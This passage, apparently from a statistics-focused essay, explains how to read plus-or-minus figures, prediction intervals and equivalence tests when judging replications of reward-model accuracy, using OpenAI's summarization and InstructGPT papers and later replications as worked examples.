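The standard deviation describes how far single runs fall from their mean. More runs make it a better estimate but do not make it systematically smaller. The standard error describes how precisely the runs determine the training recipe's average accuracy, and it halves when the number of runs quadruples. The last two rows would be the same if the team had not trained the other four models.

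The multiplier 1.96 is right when the true standard deviation is known. A standard deviation estimated from a few runs may be far too low, so the t distribution gives a larger multiplier: 2.78 for five runs, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses the t distribution for its three seeds. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses 1.96 for 20 runs, where the choice hardly matters because the t multiplier would be 2.09.

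A reader who knows the number of runs can convert one form of the plus-or-minus into another. The table gives each form as a multiple of the standard deviation over runs.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval, normal | 95% interval, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | ± 1.39 | ± 8.98 |
| 3 | 0.58 | ± 1.13 | ± 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | ± 0.98 | ± 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | ± 0.88 | ± 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | ± 0.62 | ± 0.72 |
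| 20 | 0.22 | ± 0.44 | ± 0.47 |

With three to five runs, the standard deviation is about the same size as the half-width of a 95% interval based on the normal distribution, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which one a paper reports. Yang and colleagues report 68.2 ± 0.6%, where 0.6 is the standard deviation over three runs. The standard error is 0.35 points, and the 95% interval based on the t distribution is ± 1.5 points.

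Two runs give a very imprecise estimate of the mean, even when their scores are close. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) lists a best score of 0.658 ± 0.001 for one language model trained to write code, where the ± is a standard deviation over two seeds. The 95% interval for the mean is ± 0.009, nine times as wide.

The label on a plus-or-minus can also be wrong. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) has a table headed "Six-seed CI" that contains standard deviations. In one row, a language model solved 51, 48, 50, 40, 53 and 51 problems out of 200, a mean of 24.4% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the mean is ± 2.4 points, so the wrong heading makes little difference here, but only because the two figures are nearly equal when there are six results. The seeds in this table select the test problems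 and play no part in training. With 200 problems, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

### Which variation each figure covers

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the ± for an approximate 95% confidence interval, but it doesn't account for any additional source of uncertainty. The ± reflects only the variation across whatever the researchers repeated or resampled.

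| Calculation | Comparisons | Labelers | Seeds | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with new seeds, one test set | No | No | Yes | No |
| Runs with new seeds and new pretraining, one test set | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bootstrap over comparisons, one model | Yes | Only if each labeler gave few of the labels | No | No |
| Bootstrap over whole labelers, one model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bootstrap over comparisons and seeds | Yes | Only if each labeler gave few of the labels | Yes | No |

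A small ± can therefore accompany an uncertain result. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for training language models with written grading criteria, reports a final win rate of 45.0 ± 0.0% against answers from GPT-4.1. The ± is the standard deviation over three runs with different seeds, which all had a win rate of exactly 45.0% on the same 300 prompts. With so few prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of 2.9 points, or ± 5.6 points as a 95% interval. The exact match is also partly luck, since two equally good runs with different outcomes on 10% of the prompts would typically differ by 1.8 points in win rate. The single run in the paper's main experiment reached 47%. The paper measures sampling error separately, with a paired bootstrap over the 300 prompts.

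Some researchers put both sources of variation into one interval. In *Poolwise*, every bootstrap draw resamples the seeds as well as the data. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 reward models (20 settings with three seeds each) and calculated two kinds of interval. One resamples only prompts, so it applies to the specific models they trained. The other also resamples the seeds.

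Bootstrapping over seeds works poorly when there are only a few. For the mean of three runs, the bootstrap standard error is on average about 18% smaller than the ordinary one, and it doesn't account for how poorly three runs determine the spread. Drawing 10,000 bootstrap samples does not help, because they all reuse the same three models. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* makes it a rule to treat seeds as the units of replication and never count bootstrap samples as additional training runs.

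### One standard error or a 95% interval

OpenAI's two best-known papers on reward models use different conventions for error bars. Stiennon and colleagues state in a footnote that theirs are one standard error throughout the paper, and they estimated the errors in their agreement tables by bootstrap. Doubling the number after the ± gives roughly a 95% interval. Their 6.7B reward model scored 70.8 ± 1.8% on summaries by the small policy, so its interval is about 67% to 74%. This interval doesn't include variation between seeds, because they bootstrapped the results of one selected model.

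"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (Ouyang et al.), the InstructGPT paper, states in a caption that all its error bars are 95% confidence intervals. If the ± figures in its text are also 95% intervals, ± 2 in the earlier paper represents the same uncertainty as ± 4 in this one.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and compare this with the 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers from the summarization project. The ± 4% is one standard error, so the 95% interval would be about 73 ± 8%. The ± 1.5% may already be a 95% interval, but this is uncertain because the caption may refer only to the graphs. The number of comparisons with two labels would help to settle this, since a standard error of 1.5 points corresponds to about 900 independent comparisons, and a 95% interval of ± 1.5 points to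 about 3,400.

The conference also had a checklist with a question on whether the paper reported error bars, for example over random seeds. Ouyang and colleagues answered yes, but readers can't tell from that answer what any particular ± covers.

### InstructGPT's test on held-out labelers

The same problem affects one of the few experiments on whether reward models learn more than the tastes of the people who labeled their training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They used five-fold cross-validation, training a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups and testing it on the fifth, with each group left out once. With three seeds, they presumably trained 15 models. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on the held-out labelers and 72.4 ± 0.4% on the labelers in the training groups.

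The paper does not explain how the team calculated these two ± figures. If the 0.9 reflects differences between results, those results could be five group averages or the individual results of 15 models. The table shows the implied standard deviation of the results under each reading.

| If the 0.9 is | Five group averages | 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
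| A standard error | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Half of a normal 95% interval | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |

The plus-or-minus could also be sampling error from the test comparisons. It would then imply about 2,600 independent comparisons if it is a standard error, or about 10,000 if it is a 95% interval.

The 15 models are not 15 independent experiments. Two models that leave out different groups still share three of their four training groups, or about 75% of their data. Three models that leave out the same group share all their training data and their test labels, and differ only in the seed. Suppose accuracy varies by 2 points (one standard deviation) from one held-out group to another and by 0.5 points between seeds. Ignoring the overlap in training data, the standard error of the overall average is then

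$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5}+\frac{0.5^2}{15}} \approx 0.90 \text{ points}.$$

Treating all 15 results as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.5 points. Averaging the three seeds within each group and calculating the standard error from the five averages avoids this mistake. However, this method still ignores the shared training data, which can make the five averages rise and fall together. A single round of cross-validation cannot show how strong that effect is.

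The 2.8-point gap between held-out and training labelers is still probably real. If both ± figures are standard errors and the two accuracies are independent, the gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero, just past the 5% threshold of 2.78 for five groups. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the gap is 5.6 standard errors. The same models produced both accuracies, so a better analysis would calculate the gap separately for each left-out group and check how much the five gaps vary, but the paper does not report them.

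Cross-validation also rules out the explanation that the held-out and training-labeler averages differ only because some groups' labels are harder to predict. A harder group lowers the held-out average in one round and the training-labeler average in the other four, so if all groups count equally, differences in difficulty cancel out.

Most of what the models learned applied to other labelers too. They were 22.4 points better than chance on training labelers and 19.6 points better on held-out labelers, so they kept seven-eighths of their advantage. But all five groups came from one team of about 40 people who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about people outside that team. A second, unscreened group of labelers judged the finished language models but took no part in this cross-validation.

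### Errors in printed figures

The appendix of the InstructGPT paper gives the same two accuracies with the labels reversed. It reports 72.4 ± 0.4% as "inter-group" accuracy, which should mean accuracy on the held-out group, and 69.6 ± 0.9% as "intra-group" accuracy. Taken literally, this means the models predicted the preferences of held-out labelers better than those of the labelers they were trained on. The main text is more plausible, since it describes a small decrease on held-out labelers. The ± figures also fit the main text, because an average over one group of labelers should vary more than an average over four.

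Stiennon and colleagues' paper contains a similar slip with larger consequences. The text gives the 1.3B reward model's accuracy on news summaries as 62.4%, but the full table in the appendix gives 64.8%. The table lists 62.4% as the accuracy of always choosing the longer summary, so someone probably copied the number from the wrong column. The 6.7B model scored 66.5%, so its lead is 4.1 points by the text and 1.7 points by the table. In a paired analysis, the first lead would be 3.0 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the larger model is better on news. The second would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero, too few to settle the question.

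Other figures in the same paper also differ between the text and the appendix:

| Result | Text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model prefers the improved summary | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| 6.7B model prefers the improved summary | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| People prefer the improved summary | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 6.7B model prefers improvements that shorten the summary | 62.6% | 66.0% |
| 6.7B model prefers the original to a version with reversed roles | 97.2% | 97.4% |

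The team more likely updated the data or the calculation without correcting the text everywhere, since copying from the wrong column is unlikely to explain so many differences.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a table is consistent with itself. The appendix lists results for edits that shortened a summary, edits that lengthened it, and all edits together. For the 6.7B model these are 66.0%, 89.2% and 83.7%, which implies that about 76% of the edits made the summary longer. The results for the 1.3B model and for people imply the same share. An error in a single cell would probably have made these shares disagree, though their agreement does not prove that the appendix is right.

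### Stating what an interval leaves out

Conferences now ask authors for most of the information missing from these older papers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reprints the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Under these guidelines, authors should state which "factors of variability" their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether a figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. A complete description of the five runs above would be: "mean accuracy 69.1% over five seeds, standard deviation 0.6 points; standard error from 2,000 test comparisons, 1.0 point for a single model."

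Several papers from 2026 go further and state what their intervals omit. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) trained one model for each main result, always with the same seed. It explains that its intervals cover only the choice of test items and that a model trained with a different seed could score outside them. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages each problem's results over seeds and then resamples the problems. It notes that its intervals leave out variation between seeds, and it reports each seed's result separately. The effect it studies has the same direction in all 15 combinations of model and seed, which the intervals alone could not show.

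Plesner and colleagues report intervals that reflect differences between seeds but not the choice of problems. They used a fixed set of 90 programming problems and point out that they did not resample it. When they deliberately corrupted 20% of the training rewards, the average score stayed within one point of the score with correct rewards. But the 95% interval for the change ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so they do not conclude that the loss is under one point.

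*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also states its unit of resampling. It measures how often automated reviewers rank a high-quality scientific paper above a low-quality one, and it resamples whole papers instead of pairs to account for clustering.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use different units of observation for different claims. To compare ways of combining reward models, they resample 120 test prompts. To test the effect on training a language model, they run a pilot with three seeds and treat each seed as one observation. They describe the pilot as underpowered and conclude that it shows neither a benefit nor the absence of one.

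## How to judge one new result against a published one

A team that trains a reward model by a published recipe rarely gets exactly the published accuracy, so it has to decide whether the gap needs an explanation. The published 95% confidence interval is too narrow for judging whether the new accuracy is consistent with the old one, although many people use it this way. It covers only the uncertainty in the published figure, and the new result has its own random error.

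### How often a confidence interval contains the next result

If a published accuracy and a new one are independent estimates of the same true value, with the same standard error, the new one falls outside the published 95% interval about one time in six. The variances of the two estimates add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard deviations of the difference. A normal distribution has 83.4% of its probability within that distance of its mean, which leaves 16.6% outside.

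*Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) describes a survey of researchers who had published in leading journals of psychology, neuroscience and medicine. Most of them seemed to believe that a 95% interval contains about 95% of future results, but the average is 83.4% for equally precise replications. The percentage is 95% if the interval is centered on the true value and less than 50% if it misses the true value. If the ± is one standard error, as in the paper by Stiennon and colleagues, the range contains the next result only about 52% of the time.

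The problem is often worse when the interval describes the mean of several training runs and the new result is a single run. With five seeds and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval based on the t distribution has a half-width of $2.776\,s/\sqrt{5}$. A new run differs from the published mean by an amount whose estimated standard deviation is $s\sqrt{1+1/5}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{2.776\,s/\sqrt{5}}{s\sqrt{1+1/5}} = \frac{2.776}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.13.$$

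A t distribution with four degrees of freedom has 68% of its probability between −1.13 and 1.13, so the interval misses almost a third of new runs. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of seeds:

| Published runs | Single new runs inside the 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 35% |

When a published mean is averaged over more seeds, a smaller share of new single runs falls inside its interval, because extra seeds narrow the interval for the mean but not the spread of single runs. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments. When the original study had 500 participants and the replication had 25, the original study's 95% interval contained only 32.9% of the replication means.

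Some people mistakenly treat the published figure as exact and check only whether it falls inside an interval around the new result. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, objects that this ignores the uncertainty of the original result and so finds differences too easily.

### A prediction interval for one new run

A prediction interval takes both errors into account. Suppose a paper reports $k$ runs with a mean of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$. If a new team follows the same recipe and tests one run on the same comparisons, the 95% prediction interval for its accuracy is

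$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}},$$

where $t$ is the multiplier for $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 represents the variance of the new run and the $1/k$ represents the variance of the published mean. This is Spence and Stanley's formula for a replication with a single observation.

The 6.9B reward model of Huang and colleagues had an average accuracy of 68.9% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over four seeds. The multiplier for four runs is 3.18, so the half-width is

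$$3.18 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

A new run should therefore score between 67.5% and 70.3%. The 95% interval for the mean, 68.3% to 69.5% (± 0.6 points), is too narrow for this comparison. It would make an ordinary new run at 67.8% look like a failed replication. If the new team averages $m$ runs, the 1 under the root becomes $1/m$. With four new runs, the interval for their average shrinks to ± 0.9 points.

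The formula assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed and that the new run varies for the same reasons as the published ones. Starting from a different pretraining run adds variation that the published seeds did not include. The only input from the new experiment is the number of runs, so a team can calculate the interval before training.

### When the test comparisons differ

If the new team uses other comparisons, the accuracy can also change because one sample happens to be easier. Suppose both test sets are independent random samples from one population, with the same kinds of prompts, the same policies and the same group of labelers. For a published test set of $n$ comparisons and a new one of $m$, the extra variance is

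$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

To combine the two sources, one can square the half-width for each, add the squares and take the root:

$$\text{half-width} \approx \sqrt{t^2s^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big) + 1.96^2\,p(1-p)\Big(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\Big)}.$$

The table applies this to the accuracy of 68.9%, assuming for illustration that the published test set had 10,000 independent comparisons.

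| Test set for the new run | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| The same comparisons | ± 1.4 points |
| 10,000 new comparisons | ± 1.9 points |
| 1,000 new comparisons | ± 3.3 points |
| 500 new comparisons | ± 4.4 points |

With 1,000 new comparisons, the choice of test set contributes far more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. The intervals are slightly too wide because the spread between seeds already includes some noise from the limited test set. If many comparisons share a prompt, the intervals are too narrow, and multiplying the sampling variance by the design effect corrects this. No formula covers comparing results on test sets from different populations, such as Reddit summaries and chatbot answers.

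### When the paper reports only one run

Many papers train a reward model once and don't report how much accuracy varies between seeds. Anyone comparing a new result with one from such a paper has to use a standard deviation from similar models and say where it comes from. If each result comes from one run and both models are tested on the same comparisons, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation between runs. The table shows how large the gap could be by chance for three published values of the standard deviation between runs. The last column uses the t distribution because each of these values was estimated from a few runs.

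| Source of the spread | Standard deviation | 95% range for the gap, if the spread is exact | 95% range, allowing for few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 12 runs at three model sizes | 0.31 points | ± 0.9 points | ± 1.0 points |
| Yang and colleagues, 3 runs | 0.6 points | ± 1.7 points | ± 3.7 points |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 5 runs with a fixed selection rule | 1.1 points | ± 3.0 points | ± 4.3 points |

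A gap of 1.5 points between two runs needs an explanation when judged by the first spread, but not when judged by the other two. An honest report gives both conclusions and explains why one spread fits the case best.

A standard deviation borrowed from another paper should come from the same test and a similar model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the standard deviation on one part of RewardBench 2 was 7.2 points, so two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 10 points there.

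*Dr. Free* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to answer questions by searching, compares three runs of its method with a single published run of a rival method, Dr. Zero. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Dr. Free averaged 37.1% (standard deviation 0.63 points), and Dr. Zero scored 32.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. Free averaged 40.05% (standard deviation 0.08 points), and Dr. Zero scored 37.2%. The paper calls this a robustness check "rather than a formal significance test" because nobody had repeated the Dr. Zero runs.

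A prediction interval requires assuming that Dr. Zero varies as much between runs as *Dr. Free* did at the same size. Under that assumption, Dr. Zero's single run should fall within 3.1 points of the *Dr. Free* average for the 3B model and within 0.4 points for the 7B model. The actual gaps, 4.5 and 2.9 points, are both too large to be chance. But three runs can agree closely by luck, so the 7B spread may be too low an estimate. If the 3B spread is used for both sizes, the 7B interval also becomes ± 3.1 points, and the 2.9-point gap falls just inside it.

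### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

Checking whether a new result lies in the prediction interval is the same as testing whether the gap between it and the published result differs significantly from zero. A result outside the interval is evidence of a real difference, but a result inside it may only mean that the test was too imprecise to detect one.

Suppose a team tries to replicate the 6.9B model but trains the 2.8B model by mistake. The smaller model's average accuracy is 66.9%, two points below the larger model's. On the original comparisons, the interval is ± 1.4 points, so 66.9% falls outside it and the team would probably notice the mistake. On 1,000 new comparisons, the interval is ± 3.3 points, and the smaller model's accuracy would fall inside it about four times in five.

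An imprecise original makes this worse. In an example from *Replication Studies*, a study with 30 people per group found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations and a replication with 100 per group found exactly zero, yet the difference between the two is only just significant (p = 0.048). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, a report on repeated laboratory experiments, calls it ironic that an uncertain finding is harder to disconfirm. Under the prediction-interval test, 56 of the report's 97 originally positive effects counted as successful replications.

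A conclusion should claim only what the test behind it can show. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 measures of whether a result replicates and concluded that each answers a different question. A prediction interval can show that two results disagree but not that they agree, which requires another method.

### Equivalence tests

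Two accuracies are almost never exactly equal, so a claim that they agree needs a margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter. The team should set the margin before seeing the new result so that it can't choose one just wide enough to pass. *Replication Studies* suggests setting it with the original researchers where possible. In one psychology replication, the original team said it considered an effect of 50 milliseconds or less negligible. For reward models, a natural reference is the accuracy gained by using a larger model. A margin of one point would rule out an error half as large as the gain from a 2.8B model to a 6.9B one.

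*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which comes from drug research. With a margin of $\Delta$, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of $-\Delta$ or lower, and a second checks whether they rule out a gap of $+\Delta$ or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test excludes 5% at one end.

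An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The examples assume an equivalence margin of one point and two experiments that use the same test comparisons, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

| Published and new runs | Gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | −0.3 | −0.85 to 0.25 | −0.99 to 0.39 | Agreement within one point |
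| 4 and 4 | −1.2 | −1.75 to −0.65 | −1.89 to −0.51 | A real difference, perhaps larger than the margin |
| 20 and 20 | −0.5 | −0.71 to −0.29 | −0.76 to −0.24 | A real difference, but smaller than the margin |
| 4 and 1 | −0.6 | −1.65 to 0.45 | −2.02 to 0.82 | Undecided |

In this example, the 90% interval from one new run extends 1.05 points to each side. A single run therefore cannot establish agreement within one point, even if its accuracy is exactly 68.9%, because the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin.

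Using new test comparisons makes the claim much harder to support. Because of sampling error alone, each test set would need more than 11,600 comparisons before an observed gap of zero could pass, and about 37,000 for an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero. Rerunning the model on the original comparisons avoids the need for such large test sets.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to state the margin whenever they report that two results are equivalent. Equivalence within five points is a much weaker finding than equivalence within half a point.

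### The small telescopes test

Papers often claim that one training method beats another without stating the smallest advantage that would count. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) derives this threshold from the original study's sample size. The title comes from an analogy in which one astronomer reports a planet and another, using a larger telescope, finds nothing. The planet may still exist, but the first telescope was probably too weak to have detected it.

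The threshold is the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting as significant. For a large sample, this is about 1.5 standard errors of the original estimate. If the replication rules out an effect that large, it contradicts the original evidence, but a smaller effect may still be real.

Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises accuracy by 3.0 points on 1,000 comparisons, and that exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of them. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, so the gain is significant, and the threshold is about 1.9 points. A second team tests the same two models on 2,500 new comparisons and finds a gain of 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The upper end of the 90% interval is 1.6 points, which is below the threshold, so the replication contradicts the original evidence. With only 500 comparisons, the upper end would have been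 3.1 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

The small telescopes rule sets a replication's sample at 2.5 times the original, which gives roughly an 80% chance of ruling out the threshold effect if the true effect is zero. Simonsohn (2016), in *The 90x75x50 heuristic*, argues that this is a better way to plan a replication than using the published effect, which is partly luck. In a simulation of replications of a study with 50 people per group, a rule based on the observed effect gave an average sample of 133 per group, with a standard deviation of 50, while the small telescopes rule always gave 125.

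*Replication Studies* points out that the choice of 33% is arbitrary. The threshold also depends only on the size of the original study, so with a very large test set it would be a fraction of a point, a difference that may be too small to matter. The example treats the two models as fixed, so a team that retrains both methods must add the variation between seeds.

### When the published figure is the best of several

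All these calculations are valid only if the published figure is a typical result of its recipe. If the original team reported its best seed, a new run will probably score lower even if nothing has changed (regression to the mean). For example, if the team reported the highest test set accuracy from five seeds, a sixth run of the same recipe is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has only a 1 in 6 chance of beating the published figure. With ten seeds, the chance is 1 in 11.

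Before judging the gap, the new team should subtract the expected gain from choosing the best seed from the published accuracy. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, a published 70.0% corresponds to a typical run of about 69.1%. If the paper does not say how many seeds were tried, the new team can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible seed counts to see whether selection could explain the gap.

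Whether a paper gets published also depends on its results. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, argues that published effects are systematically too large when journals accept only significant results. A paper that introduces a training method is usually published because the method beat its baseline, so the advantage may be smaller in a replication.

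### What to check first

Chance is the last explanation to consider, because the formulas apply only when the two experiments match. Differences in setup can also have much larger effects. A sensible order is:

1. **The comparisons.** Check that the prompts, responses, labels and filtering are the same.
2. **The scoring rule.** Check how each team treated ties and averaged the parts of the test.
3. **The model and its training data.** Compare the size, the starting model, the training comparisons and the number of passes through them.
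4. **Chance.** Calculate the prediction interval, with an allowance for selection. To claim agreement, run an equivalence test as well.

If the original team has released its trained model, the new team can score it with their own code to check quickly whether the two results differ because of the test. If the model reaches its published accuracy, the test is the same, and the difference must come from training or chance.

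A recent dispute shows how much a result can depend on the setup. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) argued that ordinary training with human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Using the original code, they reproduced the pattern on questions about long stories, where the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell slightly. But the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and it did not give the reward model the story at all.

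After the critics supplied the missing text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because human judges also work without the full text. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned this, and that the judges in the earlier study it followed had other help. The critics had retested only one setting and had not repeated the experiments with people. Both sides' results are compatible with the same code working as written, so the dispute is over whether the setup represents ordinary training, and a prediction interval cannot settle that.

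## Replications of OpenAI's summarization reward models

OpenAI released its human comparisons of summaries with its 2020 paper, and other teams have since trained their own reward models on them. Three of these teams reported accuracies averaged over several seeds. The first were Gleave and Irving (2022), who concluded in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that they had replicated OpenAI's results. Eisenstein and colleagues followed in 2023, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the whole summarization project. The three teams' results can be compared with OpenAI's findings on how accurate its reward models were and how much accuracy rises with model size.

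### The replication by Gleave and Irving

Gleave and Irving wanted to know whether disagreement among several reward models shows where their predictions are uncertain. They first checked that their models were about as accurate as OpenAI's. The replication was not fully independent, because Irving had advised the OpenAI team on earlier versions of the project, but he and Gleave used different language models and their own training code.

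They started from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117, 417 and 1,347 million parameters. They added a scoring layer to each model and trained the whole network on 92,858 comparisons, using five seeds at each size. They kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy on 33,083 validation comparisons, then tested it on 50,719 other comparisons of Reddit summaries and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

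The table shows their results. The last two columns give the standard deviation between seeds under two readings of the ±.

| Size and test | Reported accuracy | Seed spread, if ± is an interval for the mean | Seed spread, if the division by √5 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M, Reddit | 60.71 ± 2.11% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 417M, Reddit | 61.84 ± 3.00% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,347M, Reddit | 64.84 ± 1.63% | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
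| 117M, news | 58.68 ± 3.56% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 417M, news | 61.37 ± 4.99% | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,347M, news | 65.90 ± 3.27% | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |

Gleave and Irving describe the ± as a 95% confidence interval from a t distribution, "based on the mean and standard deviation across 5 seeds". The half-width of such an interval for the mean is $2.776\,s/\sqrt{5}$, so ± 1.63 implies a standard deviation $s$ of 1.3 points. But the division by √5 is easy to forget in code, and if it was left out here, the standard deviation is only 0.6 points and the printed intervals are more than twice as wide as they should be. The description fits both readings. Below, we use the first unless stated otherwise, because it is what "95% confidence interval" normally means.

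The two researchers compared their 64.84% accuracy with the 57.4%, 65.8% and 67.5% that Stiennon and colleagues had published for a 1.3B reward model. They said a direct comparison was impossible because OpenAI had reported accuracy only on subsets of the data that the researchers could not reconstruct.

An accuracy between 57.4% and 67.5% is weak evidence of replication. The 117M model also falls in this range, at 60.71%, although it is less than a tenth the size of OpenAI's model. The published range is wide because the subsets differ in difficulty. In these subsets, both summaries in a pair came from the same policy, while most of the released validation and test pairs had summaries from two different policies.

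### Putting both results in the same unit

The comparison table in the 2022 paper also uses ± for two different quantities. For Gleave and Irving's result, it is half the width of a 95% interval and reflects differences between seeds. For OpenAI's, it is one standard error and reflects the limited number of comparisons used to test a single trained model. As printed, the ranges 64.84 ± 1.63% and 67.5 ± 1.1% barely overlap, since the first ends at 66.5% and the second starts at 66.4%.

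Dividing 1.63 by 2.776 turns it into a standard error of 0.59 points. The gap between the two accuracies is 2.66 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.59^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 1.25 \text{ points},$$

which puts the gap 2.1 standard errors from zero. Sampling error in the new result hardly matters here, because 50,719 comparisons have a standard error of only about 0.2 points if they are independent.

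This calculation still leaves out the variation between OpenAI's seeds. If they varied as much as those in the replication, the standard error of the gap becomes

$$\sqrt{0.59^2 + 1.1^2 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.81 \text{ points},$$

and the gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The table shows the same calculation for all three published figures.

| Published accuracy of the 1.3B model | Replication minus published | Standard errors from zero | With seed variance for the published model |
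|---|---|---|---|
| 65.8 ± 2.0% | −1.0 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 67.5 ± 1.1% | −2.7 points | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 57.4 ± 2.0% | +7.4 points | 3.6 | 3.0 |

If the division by √5 is missing, the two values for the 67.5% figure are 2.4 and 2.1 standard errors, and the gap is harder to attribute to chance. The large gap in the last row is easier to explain, because those pairs came from a policy trained with human feedback, and OpenAI's reward models were also least accurate on them.

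Stiennon and colleagues also kept the best of three to ten seeds, whereas the replication averages all five of its seeds. If the 1.3-point spread between seeds entirely reflects real differences between models, choosing the best seed could have raised OpenAI's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points over a typical run. That would account for two-fifths to three-quarters of the gap to 67.5%.

This does not establish that the accuracies are equal. When seed variance is included for both accuracies, the 90% interval for the gap to 67.5% runs from −5.9 to +0.6 points. Even if the test comparisons had matched, an equivalence test could have shown agreement only to within about six points.

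The results match more closely on news summaries, although Gleave and Irving left the published news results out of their table. OpenAI's 1.3B model scored 64.8 ± 1.4% on pairs of news summaries, and the 1,347M model scored 65.90%. The 1.1-point difference is about half a standard error, even without adding seed variance to the published figure. The published standard error implies about 1,200 comparisons, roughly half the number in the released news set, so the two tests may share many comparisons.

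### The second replication

Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's recipe more closely. They started with open Pythia models and, like OpenAI, fine-tuned them on human-written summaries before training them on the comparisons. Gleave and Irving do not describe this step. Huang's team also kept OpenAI's batch size and single pass through the data, but they used the same learning rate at every model size instead of searching for the best one.

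Both replications seem to have used the same test comparisons. The notes Stiennon and colleagues published with the data divide the validation comparisons into one part for choosing models and another for final evaluations. Huang and colleagues' 1B model had an accuracy of 63.9% on the first part, 62.1% on the second and 62.8% overall. Gleave and Irving's validation and test sets contained 33,083 and 50,719 comparisons. Weighting the two accuracies by these sizes also gives 62.8%, so the second part is very probably the test set Gleave and Irving used.

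| Reward model | Accuracy on the second part | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving, 1.35B | 64.8% | 1.3 points, or 0.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1B | 62.1% | 0.3 points |
| Huang and colleagues, 2.8B | 66.9% | 0.3 points |
| Huang and colleagues, 6.9B | 68.8% | 0.2 points |

The 1.35B model is 2.7 points more accurate than the 1B model, but it is also larger. Interpolating between the 1B and 2.8B Pythia models suggests that a 1.35B Pythia model would score about 63.5%. The remaining difference of 1.3 points is 2.3 standard errors, which is not significant with so few seeds. The two replications therefore agree on accuracy to within a point or two.

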